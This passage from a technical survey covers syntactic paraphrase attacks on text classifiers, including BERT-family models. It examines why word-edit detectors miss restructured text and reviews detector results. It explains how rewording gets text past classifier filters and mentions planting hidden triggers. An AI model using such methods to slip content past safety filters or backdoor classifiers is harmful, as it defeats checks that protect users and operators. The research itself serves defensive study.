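The attacked classifiers were weak by later standards. Both were LSTMs of a 2015 design, with accuracies of 83.1% and 82.1% on unaltered text. But more accurate classifiers were also vulnerable. *Generating Syntactically Controlled Paraphrases without Using Annotated Parallel Pairs* (Huang and Chang, 2021) used SCPN against a classifier that was 91.9% accurate on SST-2 film reviews. Five paraphrases per review were enough to change its prediction for 46.7% of the reviews. Nobody checked whether those paraphrases were valid, so the true rate was presumably lower.

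*AESOP* (Sun, Ma and Peng, 2021) checked whether rewriting had changed the correct labels, using a newer paraphraser of their own and BERT as the victim. Sun, Ma and Peng collected rewrites that BERT got wrong after labelling the originals correctly, and asked people to label the rewrites afresh. Measured against the new labels, BERT was right on 18.6% of the 404 film reviews and 46.9% of the 341 items from RTE, a test of whether one sentence implies another. In those cases the rewriting had presumably changed the correct answer. BERT is therefore weak on restructured reviews, but almost half of its apparent errors on RTE were correct answers.

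### Retraining on restructured text

Adding SCPN paraphrases to the training data reduced breakage by about a quarter on SST and two fifths on SICK. The LSTM victims' accuracy on ordinary text barely changed, going from 83.1% to 83.0% on SST and from 82.1% to 82.7% on SICK. As Iyyer and colleagues point out, the attack used the same templates before and after, so the result shows robustness only to those templates.

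Later results are less encouraging. Huang and Chang retrained their SST-2 classifier on paraphrases from a different program, which cut breakage by SCPN from 46.7% to 39.6% but lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 88.9%. Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, added SCPN paraphrases to the training data of five models from the BERT family. On SST-2, four of them lost between 0.8 and 2.0 points of accuracy on the original test set. The fifth, RoBERTa-large, fell from 93.7% to 49.9%, no better than guessing. It had exactly the same accuracy after training on the output of an unrelated attack, so training probably broke down and the model gave one answer to everything. That would be a fault of the training run more than of the paraphrases. The small losses in the other four models suggest that some of SCPN's paraphrases carry the wrong label.

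### Why back-translation is a weaker test of structure

Back-translation is easy to run, but it mostly changes words rather than sentence structure, so it is not a reliable test of restructured text in general. In one example from Iyyer and colleagues, it fooled the classifier by changing "every nanosecond" to "each nanosecond" and "far more pleasurable" to "much more enjoyable", while leaving the clauses in the same order.

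In the 2018 test, 28.7% of back-translations had the same template as their source. The rest were not necessarily restructured, because an added comma or adverb is enough to change a template. Huang and Chang used a better measure. They checked how often back-translation through German produced the template of a human-readable reference paraphrase. It did so 29.0% of the time, compared with 33.6% for an exact copy of the input.

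Huang, Iyer and colleagues (2023), in *ParaAMR*, found the same tendency in three large collections of back-translated paraphrases, which typically replaced a word with a synonym. Some changes were translation errors, as when a sentence about approving a "price" became one about accepting a "prize".

So a detector that does well on back-translated text has mainly been tested on scattered changes of wording. These are closer to the attacks that edit-based detectors were built for than to rearranged clauses.

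### Generators after SCPN

SCPN needs millions of paraphrase pairs, which many languages lack. Huang and Chang's program, SynPG, needs only ordinary sentences. It takes a sentence apart into an unordered collection of words and a parse, and learns to put it back together:

```
L = − Σ_i log P(y_i = x_i | x̄, p_x, y_1, …, y_{i−1})
```

Here x̄ contains the words of sentence x in shuffled order, p_x is the parse of x, and training minimises L by making each correct word x_i as probable as possible. To paraphrase a sentence, SynPG combines its words with a different parse. For example, it turned "these children are gonna die if we don't act now" into "if we don't act now, these children will die".

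The words have to be shuffled. When Huang and Chang gave a similar network the words in their original order, it learned to copy the input and ignore the parse. Its output matched the target template 33.5% of the time, almost exactly the rate for copying the input unchanged. SynPG, which gets shuffled words, matched the template 71.0% of the time when given a full parse and 54.1% when given a template.

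A bag of words doesn't record who did what to whom, so SynPG gets the same words from "the critic praised the director" as from "the director praised the critic". Huang and Chang acknowledge the problem and rely on the decoder to produce the more plausible order. Raters judged 44.3% of SynPG's outputs to be grammatical paraphrases, compared with 63.6% for back-translation. But 28.9% of SynPG's outputs were grammatical paraphrases that also had the requested form, compared with 11.0% for back-translation.

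In the same tests, SCPN with full parses matched the template 83.9% of the time, above the 64.5% its makers reported. The test pairs came from ParaNMT-50M, the collection SCPN was trained on, so its training data may have included some of them. On three other collections, it scored between 72.3% and 87.1%.

Other work replaced the parse with an example sentence. In *Controllable Paraphrase Generation with a Syntactic Exemplar* (2019), the user supplies one sentence for its meaning and another for its grammar. The paper measures success by tree edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one parse tree into another, so close matches get partial credit. *Syntax-guided Controlled Generation of Paraphrases* (2020) added a setting for how much of the example's structure to follow.

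AESOP, from Sun, Ma and Peng, tackles the problem of unsuitable templates. It looks up sentences in its training data whose structure resembles that of the input, and checks which structures their paraphrases had. It then samples a target t for a source structure s according to how often the two occurred together:

```
P(t | s) = count(s, t) / (total count of all pairs that start with s)
```

The paraphraser is built on BART, a language model trained to repair damaged text. It writes the target parse before the paraphrase, which in tests improved both its control over sentence structure and how well it preserved meaning. In one case, it changed "by his side crouched a huge black wolfish dog" to "a huge black wolfish dog squatted down beside him".

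Sun, Ma and Peng tested how much the choice of template matters by having people judge ten paraphrases of each of 50 sentences from two datasets, a set of Quora questions and a small part of ParaNMT.

| Paraphraser | Templates | Valid, Quora | Valid, ParaNMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCPN | ten fixed ones | 33% | 17% |
| AESOP | the same ten | 58% | 49% |
| AESOP | ten chosen for the sentence | 65% | 71% |
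| AESOP | only the top choice | 100% | 90% |

SCPN looks far worse here than in 2018, when workers accepted over 80% of its outputs as paraphrases. The most likely reason is that the 2018 workers saw only sentences that had passed the filters, whereas these judges rated the output for every template. SCPN did follow the templates more closely than AESOP. When a template doesn't suit the sentence, SCPN tends to follow it but lose the meaning, while AESOP tends to write a fluent sentence that doesn't match the template.

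ParaAMR varies sentence structure by using graphs of meaning. A program converts a sentence into a graph whose nodes are concepts (know, need, they) and whose edges are the relations between them. The root node represents the main assertion. Huang, Iyer and colleagues pick a different node as the root, reverse the edges that lead to it, and have a language model turn the graph back into English. The concept at the new root tends to come first, which changes the sentence's order. For example, "I know for them to approve this price, they'll need statistical documentation" becomes "They need statistical documentation to approve these prices, I know."

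The resulting collection covers about 15 million sentences, with almost seven paraphrases each. On the top three levels of the tree, the average edit distance between a sentence and its paraphrase is 5.86, compared with 3.28 to 4.04 in the back-translated collections. Human raters saw less difference between the collections. On a scale from 1 to 3, they gave ParaAMR 1.90 for how much the structure differed, against 1.78 to 1.80 for the others, and 2.00 for preserved meaning, against 2.03 or 2.04. They also thought 26.3% of its paraphrases had lost or changed something important. The method doesn't let the user choose a structure, but its output is good for training programs that do. A version of SCPN rebuilt on BART came closer to human-written paraphrases when trained on ParaAMR than when trained on back-translations, although the gain was negligible on one of the three test sets.

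Kassem and Saad trained a paraphraser to fool a target classifier, without controlling which sentence structure it produces. They used reinforcement learning, which gives the paraphraser feedback that SCPN lacked. Half of the reward measures how little probability the classifier assigns to the correct label, and the other half measures whether the original sentence and its paraphrase imply each other.

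### Asking a language model for a form

General language models can paraphrase almost anything fluently, but in tests up to 2025 these special-purpose programs controlled structure better. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Controlled Generation Tasks* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT, with five worked examples in its prompt, to AESOP, a model of only 140 million parameters. On the Quora questions, ChatGPT's outputs were on average 1.4 tree edits away from the requested structure, and AESOP's were 0.3 away. ChatGPT did better when it had a sentence to imitate than when it had a parse and an explanation of it.

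AESOP also scored far higher on meaning, but this comparison is less reliable. The scores count the words that a paraphrase shares with one reference paraphrase, so a good paraphrase that uses different words scores lower.

Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test in *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*. They gave GPT-4 a complete tree with blanks for the words and asked for a sentence that fits. The result matched the tree exactly 17.6% of the time without examples and 19.5% with five. GPT-4 often added words that the tree had no place for. For example, when asked for a sentence of the form "There is [adverb] a [noun]", it wrote "There is clearly a big problem". Even with a correct answer in the prompt, it produced an exact match only 31.8% of the time. These figures aren't comparable to SCPN's 64.5%, which required a match on only two levels of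 the tree.

Xefteri and colleagues got much better control by steering the model from outside. They aim to sample sentences from this distribution:

```
P(y | t) ∝ p(y) · φ(t | y)
```

The term p(y) is the probability of sentence y under the language model, and it keeps the text fluent. The term φ(t | y) is the probability, according to a separate parser, that y has the tree t. The program grows several sentences in parallel, one word at a time, and scores how well each fits the tree so far. When the scores become too uneven, it drops weak candidates and duplicates strong ones. This raised the score of GPT2-large, a small model from 2019, from 12 to about 93 out of 100 on a measure of how many phrases in the output's tree match the target. Llama3-8B rose from 35 to about the same level.

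The sentences stayed fluent but became more repetitive. The method needs a full tree and can't work from a template. The experiment had no source sentence, so it measured control over structure but not whether the method preserves meaning.

Requests in plain English have had mixed success. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), a request to switch a sentence between active and passive produced a valid paraphrase about 33% of the time with ChatGPT and 39% with DeepSeek. Most of the errors were failures to make the requested change. Both models handled simpler edits, such as changing a preposition, reliably. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports that ChatGPT changed the order of a sentence successfully in 70% to 90% of attempts, depending on the method, but managed to nest one clause inside another in only 20% to 50%. (All these rates are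 round tenths, which suggests a small number of sentences per type.)

Some of these failures may occur because the sentence can't naturally take the requested structure. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) restructures sentences by rule and lists what each change requires. To become passive, a sentence must have a subject other than "it", a direct object, and a main verb other than "have". "The film has two endings" fails the last condition, and no model could turn it into a natural passive sentence.

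ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 3 are also well behind the best models of late 2026, which probably follow such instructions more closely. The published measurements cover only the older models, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

Most attackers do not need exact control over the structure. Planting a hidden trigger in a classifier may require one particular template, but getting a text past a filter requires only a structure that the filter handles badly, which is much easier to ask for. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) gave ChatGPT-4 batches of 100 sentences and asked for natural-sounding paraphrases with a different syntactic structure, suggesting passives, relative clauses and synonyms, among other means. It kept only pairs with a word overlap below 0.65, which left about 2,000. This filter removed paraphrases that shared too many words with the original,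 whereas SCPN's removed those that shared too few, so the remaining paraphrases differ from their originals in both structure and vocabulary.

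## Why does a change of structure escape a search for edits?

An edit-based detector tries to undo an attack by replacing or deleting words. If the attacker has moved a phrase instead, replacing or deleting words won't move it back. The film review that Iyyer and colleagues restructured is short enough to check this word by word:

```
original:   there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer
rewrite:    in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure
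```

For comparison, suppose another attacker fools the same classifier by changing "pleasure" to "joy" and leaving everything else alone. Ignoring punctuation, the two attacks compare with the original like this:

| Compared with the original | "pleasure" becomes "joy" | Phrase moves to the front |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct words in common | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Edit distance in words | 1 | 9 |
| Pairs of neighbouring words kept | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
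| Inversion rate | 0 | 16/28 = 0.57 |

The edit distance is so large because no single edit can move a phrase. The shortest sequence of edits deletes four words at the front, changes "a" to "the", and inserts the four words again at the end. If moving a phrase counted as one edit, the distance would be 2.

The inversion rate, from *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), is based on how many pairs of shared words appear in a different order in the two sentences. These sentences share eight words, which make 28 pairs. Each of the four words in "there is no pleasure" has switched order with each of "in", "watching", "child" and "suffer", so 16 of the pairs are inverted.

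Although the word order has changed a lot, the rewrite looks ordinary when examined a few words at a time. Moving the phrase creates only one new pair of adjacent words, "suffer" and "there", with a comma between them. The other two new pairs come from the changed article.

### Measures that need the original

A detector doesn't have the original text, so it can't compute any of the figures in the table. Morris and colleagues define each constraint on an attack as a function of the original and the altered text, C(x, x_adv). An attack program can check each constraint at every step because it starts from x.

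*Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2022) lists six automatic measures that researchers use to keep attacks inconspicuous. Five compare the altered text with the original, which a defender doesn't have. A defender can compute the sixth, perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. But perplexity may not expose the restructured review, because the review is fluent English, if slightly literary, and many unaltered sentences also begin with a prepositional phrase.

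Word swaps also tend to go from common words to rarer ones, which is how FGWS finds them. Moving a phrase has no typical direction. A reviewer could have written either version of the sentence about the child, and a paraphraser could have turned either into the other.

### Checking the review against each assumption

Edit-based detectors such as DISP assume that the attacker changed only a few words, which is true here if we count only new words. Only "the" is new, so a perfect labelling would mark one token as altered and eight as untouched. Repairing that token gives "in watching a child suffer, there is no pleasure", which still has the attacker's structure. Iyyer and colleagues don't report whether this version also fools the classifier. The repair would work if the article alone caused the mistake. That seems unlikely but possible, since adding one "s" to "film" was enough to fool BERT.

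A search for edits also relies on each changed word leaving a trace. The rewrite adds no rare word, since "the" is the most common word in English. FGWS looks up each word separately, so it would propose the same replacements for the rewrite as for the original. The change in order involves the whole sentence, so whichever word WDR removes, the other eight stay in the attacker's order.

TextShield's detector might still catch a change of structure. Its saliency scores depend on the classifier's output, which can change with word order, so a restructured sentence may produce an unusual pattern of scores. But the detector learned to recognize attacks from examples of word swaps, and moving a phrase may not produce a similar pattern.

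The last assumption, that undoing the changes restores the label, fails because replacing words with synonyms doesn't change their order.

### Ten million variants in one order

Suppose a detector knows five synonyms for every word. It can then leave each word alone or replace it in five ways, so the variants it can reach from an altered text x′ are:

```
S(x′) = { y : each word y_i is x′_i or one of its synonyms }
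size of S(x′) = 6^9 = 10,077,696     for nine words
```

If the attacker changed "pleasure" to "joy", the original is one of these ten million texts, and the detector only has to change the fourth word back to "pleasure". If the attacker moved the phrase instead, the original isn't among them, because it starts with "there" and every variant of the rewrite starts with "in" or a synonym of "in".

Trying more synonyms doesn't help. With 20 synonyms per word, there would be about 794 billion variants, all in the attacker's word order. Nine different words can be arranged in 362,880 orders, and the search covers only one of them. Most of the other orders are nonsense, so trying them all would be wasteful too. A program that could move whole phrases would have far fewer options to try, and one of them would restore the original except for the article.

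### Why a detector may still catch it

A detector doesn't have to find the original. In simplified form, its rule is:

```
flag x′ if  F(y) ≠ F(x′)  for a tested y in S(x′)
```

Some detectors look for a drop in confidence instead of a new label, but the same reasoning applies. Detection is easier when S(x′) contains the original, but any other variant that changes the classifier's answer is enough. If S(x′) leaves out the original, detection is therefore likely to fail, but not certain to.

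The restructured review may itself be an example. The classifier wrongly called it positive, and "pleasure" is the only clearly positive word in it. If WDR removed "pleasure", the remaining text would mention a suffering child and include the word "no", so the classifier might well return to negative. WDR would then flag the review because of a word that was already in the original, not because of anything the attacker changed. Clean one-line reviews can trigger the same reaction, so a detector that catches restructured text in this way will probably also flag many clean texts.

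Real paraphrases also tend to change some words. In another successful attack by Iyyer and colleagues, a review called the characters "interesting and often very creatively constructed from figure to backstory", and the paraphrase says "they are often built from memory to backstory". A detector could flag "memory", which makes little sense there. But the paraphrase also drops the praise "very creatively", and replacing the remaining words is unlikely to restore it.

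Lucky catches should be less common for changes of structure than for word swaps, for two reasons. First, detectors test few variants. For a nine-word review, FGWS tests one, WDR nine, and Randomized Substitution and Vote 25. Second, a word-swap program like TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips, which often leaves the text barely misclassified, as with the "impertinent odoriferous" review. A small change can then restore the correct label. SCPN doesn't consult the classifier, so there is no particular reason for its successes to be borderline. This second reason is a guess, since the published tests don't establish it.

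### Why ignoring word order is no remedy

A bag-of-words model ignores word order and uses only which words occur and how often, so it may seem sensible to use one against attackers who change the order.

For a detector, this is useless. Let s be a suspicion score that depends only on the words. If an attack does nothing but reorder a text x into x′, then:

```
s(x′) = s(x)
```

Whatever the threshold, the detector flags both a restructured text and its original, or neither. It flags restructured texts exactly as often as their originals, so it tells them apart no better than guessing.

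A bag-of-words classifier is immune to reordering because it gives the same label to the same words in any order. But order often determines what a sentence means. "The first film was dull and the sequel is brilliant" is a recommendation of the sequel, but swapping the two adjectives makes it a warning. A classifier that rates the sequel from the words alone will get one of these two sentences wrong.

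PAWS shows how serious this loss can be. Zhang and colleagues start from three phrases:

- Flights from New York to Florida.
- Flights to Florida from NYC.
- Flights from Florida to New York.

The second phrase means the same as the first, while the third uses the same words as the first but means something different. Existing collections had few pairs like the first and third. Among roughly 1,000 pairs of Quora questions with identical words, only 20% differed in meaning, so a model trained on them could do well by assuming that questions with the same words had the same meaning.

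To fill this gap, Zhang and colleagues built 108,463 pairs of sentences with high word overlap. One method swapped words of the same type in a sentence, such as two place names or two adjectives, and used a language model to keep only fluent results. Five people judged whether each new sentence kept the original meaning, and 88% of those made from Wikipedia sentences did not. Back-translation produced most of the pairs that did have the same meaning, such as "The team also toured in Australia in 1953" and "In 1953, the team also toured in Australia".

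The table shows how often three models correctly identified whether two questions meant the same thing. All three were trained on ordinary Quora pairs, and for the results in the last column, they were also trained on about 12,000 PAWS pairs.

| Model | Ordinary pairs | PAWS pairs | PAWS pairs, after PAWS training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| BiLSTM (reads words in sequence) | 86.3% | 34.8% | 57.6% |
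| BERT | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% |

These figures date from 2019, but they compare features more than particular models. BERT could represent word order but needed examples to learn that it mattered. The extra training didn't lower its score on ordinary pairs. The bag-of-words model learned almost nothing from the same examples, even though it counts pairs of neighbouring words as well as single ones. It scored 55.8% on the Wikipedia pairs, the same as labelling every pair "different", since 44.2% of them are paraphrases.

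A detector using the same features would fail to tell a harmless paraphrase from a change of meaning, because word overlap is high in both cases. It needs some record of where each word goes.

### How much do classifiers depend on word order?

Moving a phrase would never fool a classifier that used only the words and ignored their order. In many tests, classifiers come surprisingly close to ignoring order. The standard experiment shuffles the words of a text into nonsense and checks whether the classifier's answer stays the same.

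Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, shuffled the words in sentences given to BERT and two related models on six yes-or-no tasks. On five of them, 75% to 90% of the answers that had been correct stayed correct, where guessing would give 50%. For film reviews the figure was 84%. A classifier gave "the film 's performances are thrilling" and its shuffled versions the same positive label with near-total confidence, presumably because of "thrilling". On the sixth task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy fell to about 51% because the models labelled nearly every shuffled sentence ungrammatical. A model trained for that task could therefore detect shuffled text, but a well-formed paraphrase has no grammatical errors for it to detect.

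Larger and newer models can also infer a lot from words without relying on their order. *Reassessing the Role of Chain-of-Thought in Sentiment Analysis* (2025) swapped neighbouring words in laptop reviews. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's open language model, kept its original answer 79% of the time, and the 2-billion version did so 58% of the time. The small model's score depended heavily on the number of worked examples in its prompt, ranging from 0% with one example to 70% with twelve, so word order explains only part of the difference.

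*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Language models had to extract the answers to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, from worked reasoning. They still got 62% to 90% right when all the words of the reasoning were shuffled, but at most 3% when random words replaced the real ones. Extracting an answer is easy without word order, though, because the number may already be in the text.

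Other tasks do need word order. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) tested two multilingual relatives of BERT on filling in missing words. They were right 44% and 33% of the time on intact text, but almost never on scrambled text in any language tested. Scrambling also makes text ungrammatical, so the experiment can't separate the effect of changed word order from the effect of broken grammar.

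Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared the effects of paraphrasing and scrambling sentences. They measured how far apart each of 16 language models places different sentences internally, then correlated these distances between models. The correlation was 0.47 when both models received intact sentences, 0.44 when one received paraphrases instead, and 0.22 when one received scrambled words. In the first layer, however, scrambled sentences matched better than paraphrases, which suggests that early layers mainly represent which words are present. Exchanging who did what, as in "The doctor advised the president", hardly affected the correlation. Wu and Khosla averaged the vectors of all the words in a sentence, which may have hidden some differences of this kind.

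Training can also make a model depend more on structure than on words. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the open language model OLMo-2 on facts about places, people and works, always using the same grammatical template for each type of fact. They then reworded the prompts and measured how often the models still answered correctly.

| Model size | Training wording | Synonyms, same structure | Opposites, same structure | New structure, same meaning |
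|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 91% | 90% | 53% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 91% | 90% | 75% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 93% | 93% | 84% |

Replacing words with their opposites did less damage than changing the structure and keeping the meaning. Training on one template per type of fact is extreme, since ordinary training data is more varied. Shaib and colleagues reworded the instructions given to four existing models. On a task about whether one sentence implies another, all four did worse with a new structure than with synonyms, by 11 to 37 points. On sentiment, two did worse and two did better. Some of the scores are fractions like 0.33 and 0.67, so the sets of prompts may have been very small.

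A classifier that ignores word order most of the time can still be easy to attack, because the attacker chooses the order. In tests by Pham and colleagues, RoBERTa classifiers labelled between 62.5% and 79.6% of examples correctly in all five random shuffles, depending on the task. At least one shuffle produced a wrong answer for the other 20% to 38%.

Changing the word order can turn a model's right answer wrong or its wrong answer right. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) shuffled the words in pairs of sentences 100 times each and asked models whether the first sentence implied the second. RoBERTa labelled 90.6% of the intact pairs correctly, and it gave the correct label to at least one shuffled version of 98.7% of pairs. With three possible labels and 100 tries, a correct label by chance is unsurprising, but a pure bag-of-words model could never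 have turned a wrong answer into a right one, because the words were the same every time.

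## How well do detectors do when tested on restructured text?

Published tests differ on whether restructured text is harder to detect than word swaps. In one, three edit-based detectors scored 12 to 16 points lower on two sentence-level attacks than on word swaps, which fits the argument that searching for edits misses changes in structure. In another, a BERT-based detector recognised the output of SCPN, the template-based paraphraser, more reliably than it recognised word swaps. Both results may be right, because the tests used different attacks and different detectors.

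### TextShield's test on PAWS and T3

Shen and colleagues designed TextShield for word swaps, but in an appendix they also test its detector, along with WDR and FGWS, on other attacks. Of these, PAWS and T3 count as sentence-level, and Visual replaces letters with look-alikes. The table gives F1 scores averaged over AG News, IMDb and Yelp reviews, next to the average for the four word-swap attacks in the main experiments.

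| Detector | Word swaps | Visual | PAWS | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGWS | 82.6 | 74.2 | 68.1 | 66.3 |
| WDR | 89.8 | 80.8 | 75.3 | 74.2 |
| TextShield's detector | 92.9 | 85.0 | 80.5 | 79.5 |

For PAWS and T3, scores on individual datasets ranged from 60.4 to 70.2 with FGWS, 73.0 to 77.2 with WDR, and 76.9 to 81.4 with TextShield's detector. For comparison, a detector that flags every text gets an F1 of 66.7 when half the texts are altered.

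Shen and colleagues suggest that sentence-level attacks are harder to detect because they affect meaning at a higher level than single words. Yet Visual, which uses look-alike letters and leaves the sentence structure alone, lowered all three detectors' scores by more than half as much as T3 did. Part of the drop on T3 therefore seems to occur with any attack that isn't a word swap.

Shen and colleagues don't say exactly what they trained TextShield's detector on before testing it on PAWS and T3. In their main experiments, they trained it on word-swap attacks other than the one they tested. When they later added BERT-Attack, they also added examples of it to the training data. They describe the PAWS and T3 experiments only as similar to the main ones, so the detector was probably trained on word swaps alone.

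The scores for FGWS also contain an oddity. If a test set has equal numbers of altered and clean texts, the false positive rate follows from the F1 score F and the recall R, both written as fractions:

```
false positive rate = 2R/F − R − 1
```

On AG News, the figures reported for FGWS against the word-swap attack PWWS (F = 0.884, R = 0.801) imply a false positive rate of 1%, assuming a balanced test set. Those against T3 (F = 0.604, R = 0.603) imply 39%. FGWS doesn't learn from examples of attacks, so its false positive rate shouldn't depend on which attack produced the altered texts. Either the two tests used different thresholds or different clean texts, or the test sets weren't balanced.

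Shen and colleagues copied the word-swap scores of FGWS and WDR from earlier papers, but apparently ran both detectors themselves on PAWS and T3. The drops for these two detectors may therefore be partly due to a change of set-up. TextShield's own detector gives a fairer comparison because Shen and colleagues ran it in every test. Its score fell by 12 to 13 points.

### What PAWS and T3 do to a text

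Neither attack is syntax-controlled paraphrasing. *T3* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that adds a new sentence and leaves every original word in place.

To attack a Yelp review, T3 starts from a "seed", which can be any sentence in the review. One hostile review contained the sentence "I kept expecting to see donkeys and chickens walking around". T3 parses the seed into a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on, and encodes the tree as a vector z. It then looks for a small change z* to that vector:

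```
minimise   size of z*  +  c · max(s_other − s_target, −κ)
```

Here s_target is the classifier's score for the label the attacker wants, and s_other is its highest score for any other label. Both scores are for the whole review with the new sentence at the front. The constant κ sets the margin by which s_target must exceed s_other, and c balances the attack's success against the size of the change. T3 then turns the changed vector back into words using the seed sentence's dependency tree, so the new sentence keeps the seed's grammar.

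In this case, adding the sentence "I kept expecting to see chickens and chickens walking around" moved the classifier's rating from the most negative to the most positive. T3 mostly did not fool human readers, although their accuracy on sentiment fell from 95% to 82%.

A word search misses this added sentence for a different reason than it misses a moved phrase. "Chickens" isn't a rare word, and removing one word of the new sentence leaves the rest behind. Deleting the whole sentence would restore the original review, but no deletion can restore a review whose clauses have been reordered. A detector that tested whole sentences might therefore catch T3 and still miss a paraphrase. Confusing the two is understandable, because Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, a benchmark of attacks on language models, list T3 next to SCPN as a "syntactic" attack.

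PAWS is closer to a change of structure, but it is a collection of sentence pairs, not an attack program. Shen and colleagues don't explain how they turned it into an attack on news and reviews. They may have applied its word-swapping method, which turns "Jerry looks over Tom's shoulder and gets punched" into a sentence in which Tom gets punched. Such a swap would change the meaning but leave the topic label correct. In the original work by Zhang and colleagues, only about 3% of candidates passed the method's filters.

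The back-translated pairs in PAWS may barely change the word order. Zhang and colleagues required only that at least half of the pairs have an inversion rate above 0.02, whereas the restructured review about the suffering child has a rate of 0.57.

### A classifier trained to spot altered text

In *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense*, Wang and colleagues took a simpler approach to detection. They showed BERT clean texts and altered texts, labelled 0 and 1, and trained it to tell them apart. BERT condenses a text into one vector h, and the detector turns this into two probabilities that add up to 1:

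```
[P(clean), P(altered)] = softmax(W·h + b)
```

Training adjusts W and b along with BERT's own weights. The detector learns directly from labelled attacks, unlike detectors that compare a text's encoding with its nearest neighbours. It can use anything that separates attacks from other text, including odd words, broken grammar or an unusual clause order. It doesn't delete or replace words, or use the victim classifier.

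Wang and colleagues first trained a separate detector for each attack and dataset. MR and SST-2 consist of film reviews, and MNLI is a task of judging whether one sentence implies another. Each test used 500 clean texts and 500 altered ones, and the table shows the F1 scores.

| Attack | What it changes | MR | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Letters | 97.2 | 98.5 | 91.6 |
| TextFooler | Words | 84.6 | 85.4 | 85.8 |
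| BERT-Attack | Words | 81.5 | 89.4 | 83.6 |
| SCPN | Sentence structure | 93.8 | 91.3 | 91.2 |

SCPN's output was easier to detect than either word-swap program's on all three datasets. The largest gap was on MR, where the detector caught 93% of SCPN's rewrites and 75% of TextFooler's.

The same group reports false positive rates for a similar detector in *Distinguishing Non-natural from Natural Adversarial Samples for More Robust Pre-trained Language Model* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2022). That detector was trained first on texts put through one round of the same kinds of alteration, whether or not they fooled a classifier, and then on real attacks.

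| Dataset | SCPN caught | Clean texts flagged | TextFooler caught | Clean texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 94.5% | 4.1% | 80.2% | 3.8% |
| SST-2 | 94.6% | 12.6% | 90.6% | 18.9% |
| MNLI | 93.0% | 13.4% | 87.6% | 11.0% |

The higher detection rate for SCPN didn't come from flagging many more clean texts, but a false positive rate of 13% would still be too high for a filter that checks mostly honest reviews. The paper gives an F1 of 88.2 for SCPN on SST-2, only slightly above TextFooler's 86.5, but the 88.2 seems to be the precision. The rates in the table imply an F1 of 91.3, the same as in the other paper.

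A detector for one known attack is of limited use, so Wang and colleagues also trained a general detector on all four attacks and all their datasets together. Its F1 score for detecting SCPN was 95.0 on MR, 95.1 on SST-2 and 90.0 on MNLI, again higher than its scores for both word-swap programs. They then tested it on attacks it hadn't seen. One was a sentence-level attack based on a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to write text that a second network can't tell from real text. Another was a word-swap attack they call Alzantot.

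| Attack not used in training | MR | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN (sentence-level) | 89.2 | 88.9 | 85.2 |
| Alzantot (word-level) | 86.7 | 85.0 | 86.4 |

The unseen sentence-level attack was slightly easier to detect than the unseen word swaps on the film reviews, and slightly harder on MNLI. This is some evidence that the detector had learned more than patterns specific to particular attack programs. But its training data included SCPN's output, so it had already been trained on whole sentences written by a neural network. Wang and colleagues don't report the harder test of training the detector only on typos and word swaps and then testing it on SCPN.

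### Why the results differ

The two groups measured different things. Shen and colleagues didn't test SCPN, and Wang and colleagues didn't test PAWS, T3, WDR or FGWS. A BERT classifier could detect restructured text that FGWS and WDR miss, because it uses the whole sentence while they rely on rare or influential words.

Training probably explains much of the overall difference in scores. The BERT detector was trained on thousands of examples of the attack it was tested on, while TextShield's detector was probably trained on neither PAWS nor T3. With up to 100 altered texts to learn from, Wang and colleagues' detector reached 95.0% accuracy on DeepWordBug's typos but only 74.6% on TextFooler's word swaps. More examples improved its accuracy on TextFooler until it had about 4,000. But familiarity with an attack can't explain why SCPN was easier to detect than TextFooler, because the detectors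 were trained on both.

The better explanation may be that SCPN's rewrites are badly written. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a review that begins "You don't have to know about music to appreciate the film's easygoing blend" becomes "Why don't you know about music to appreciate the movie's easytravel mixture". The statement has turned into a baffling question, and "easytravel" isn't a word. A detector could catch this rewrite without using clause order at all. Wang and colleagues required a minimum similarity between each rewrite and its original, but set it at only 0.4.

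Word-swap programs also produce bad writing. TextFooler's version of the same review includes the phrase "to acknowledging the film's easygoing mixtures of mockery and ballad". *Adversarial GLUE* tested 14 attack methods and found that around 90% of the resulting examples either changed the meaning or misled human readers as well. Its filters removed 89% to 91% of the SST-2 examples from each of SCPN, T3 and TextFooler. The filters also dropped attacks that failed against other models, so these rates may reflect more than poor writing, but they don't suggest that SCPN is unusually clumsy.

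SCPN's output may instead be unusually easy to recognise. One small network generates every word, so the output reflects that network's vocabulary and phrasing, and the sentences follow a short list of templates. TextFooler leaves most of the human author's sentence intact, so its output contains less machine-generated text to recognise. On this view, the BERT detector mainly learned SCPN's style, and text with the same structures from a better paraphrasing system would be harder to detect.

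Recent work on detectors of AI-written text makes this more plausible. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) reports that detectors rated human text as more like AI text after the paraphrasing program DIPPER rewrote it, apparently because DIPPER leaves its own patterns in the text. However, Iyyer and colleagues found that SCPN changes far fewer words than uncontrolled paraphrasers, so the patterns it leaves in vocabulary may be fairly weak.

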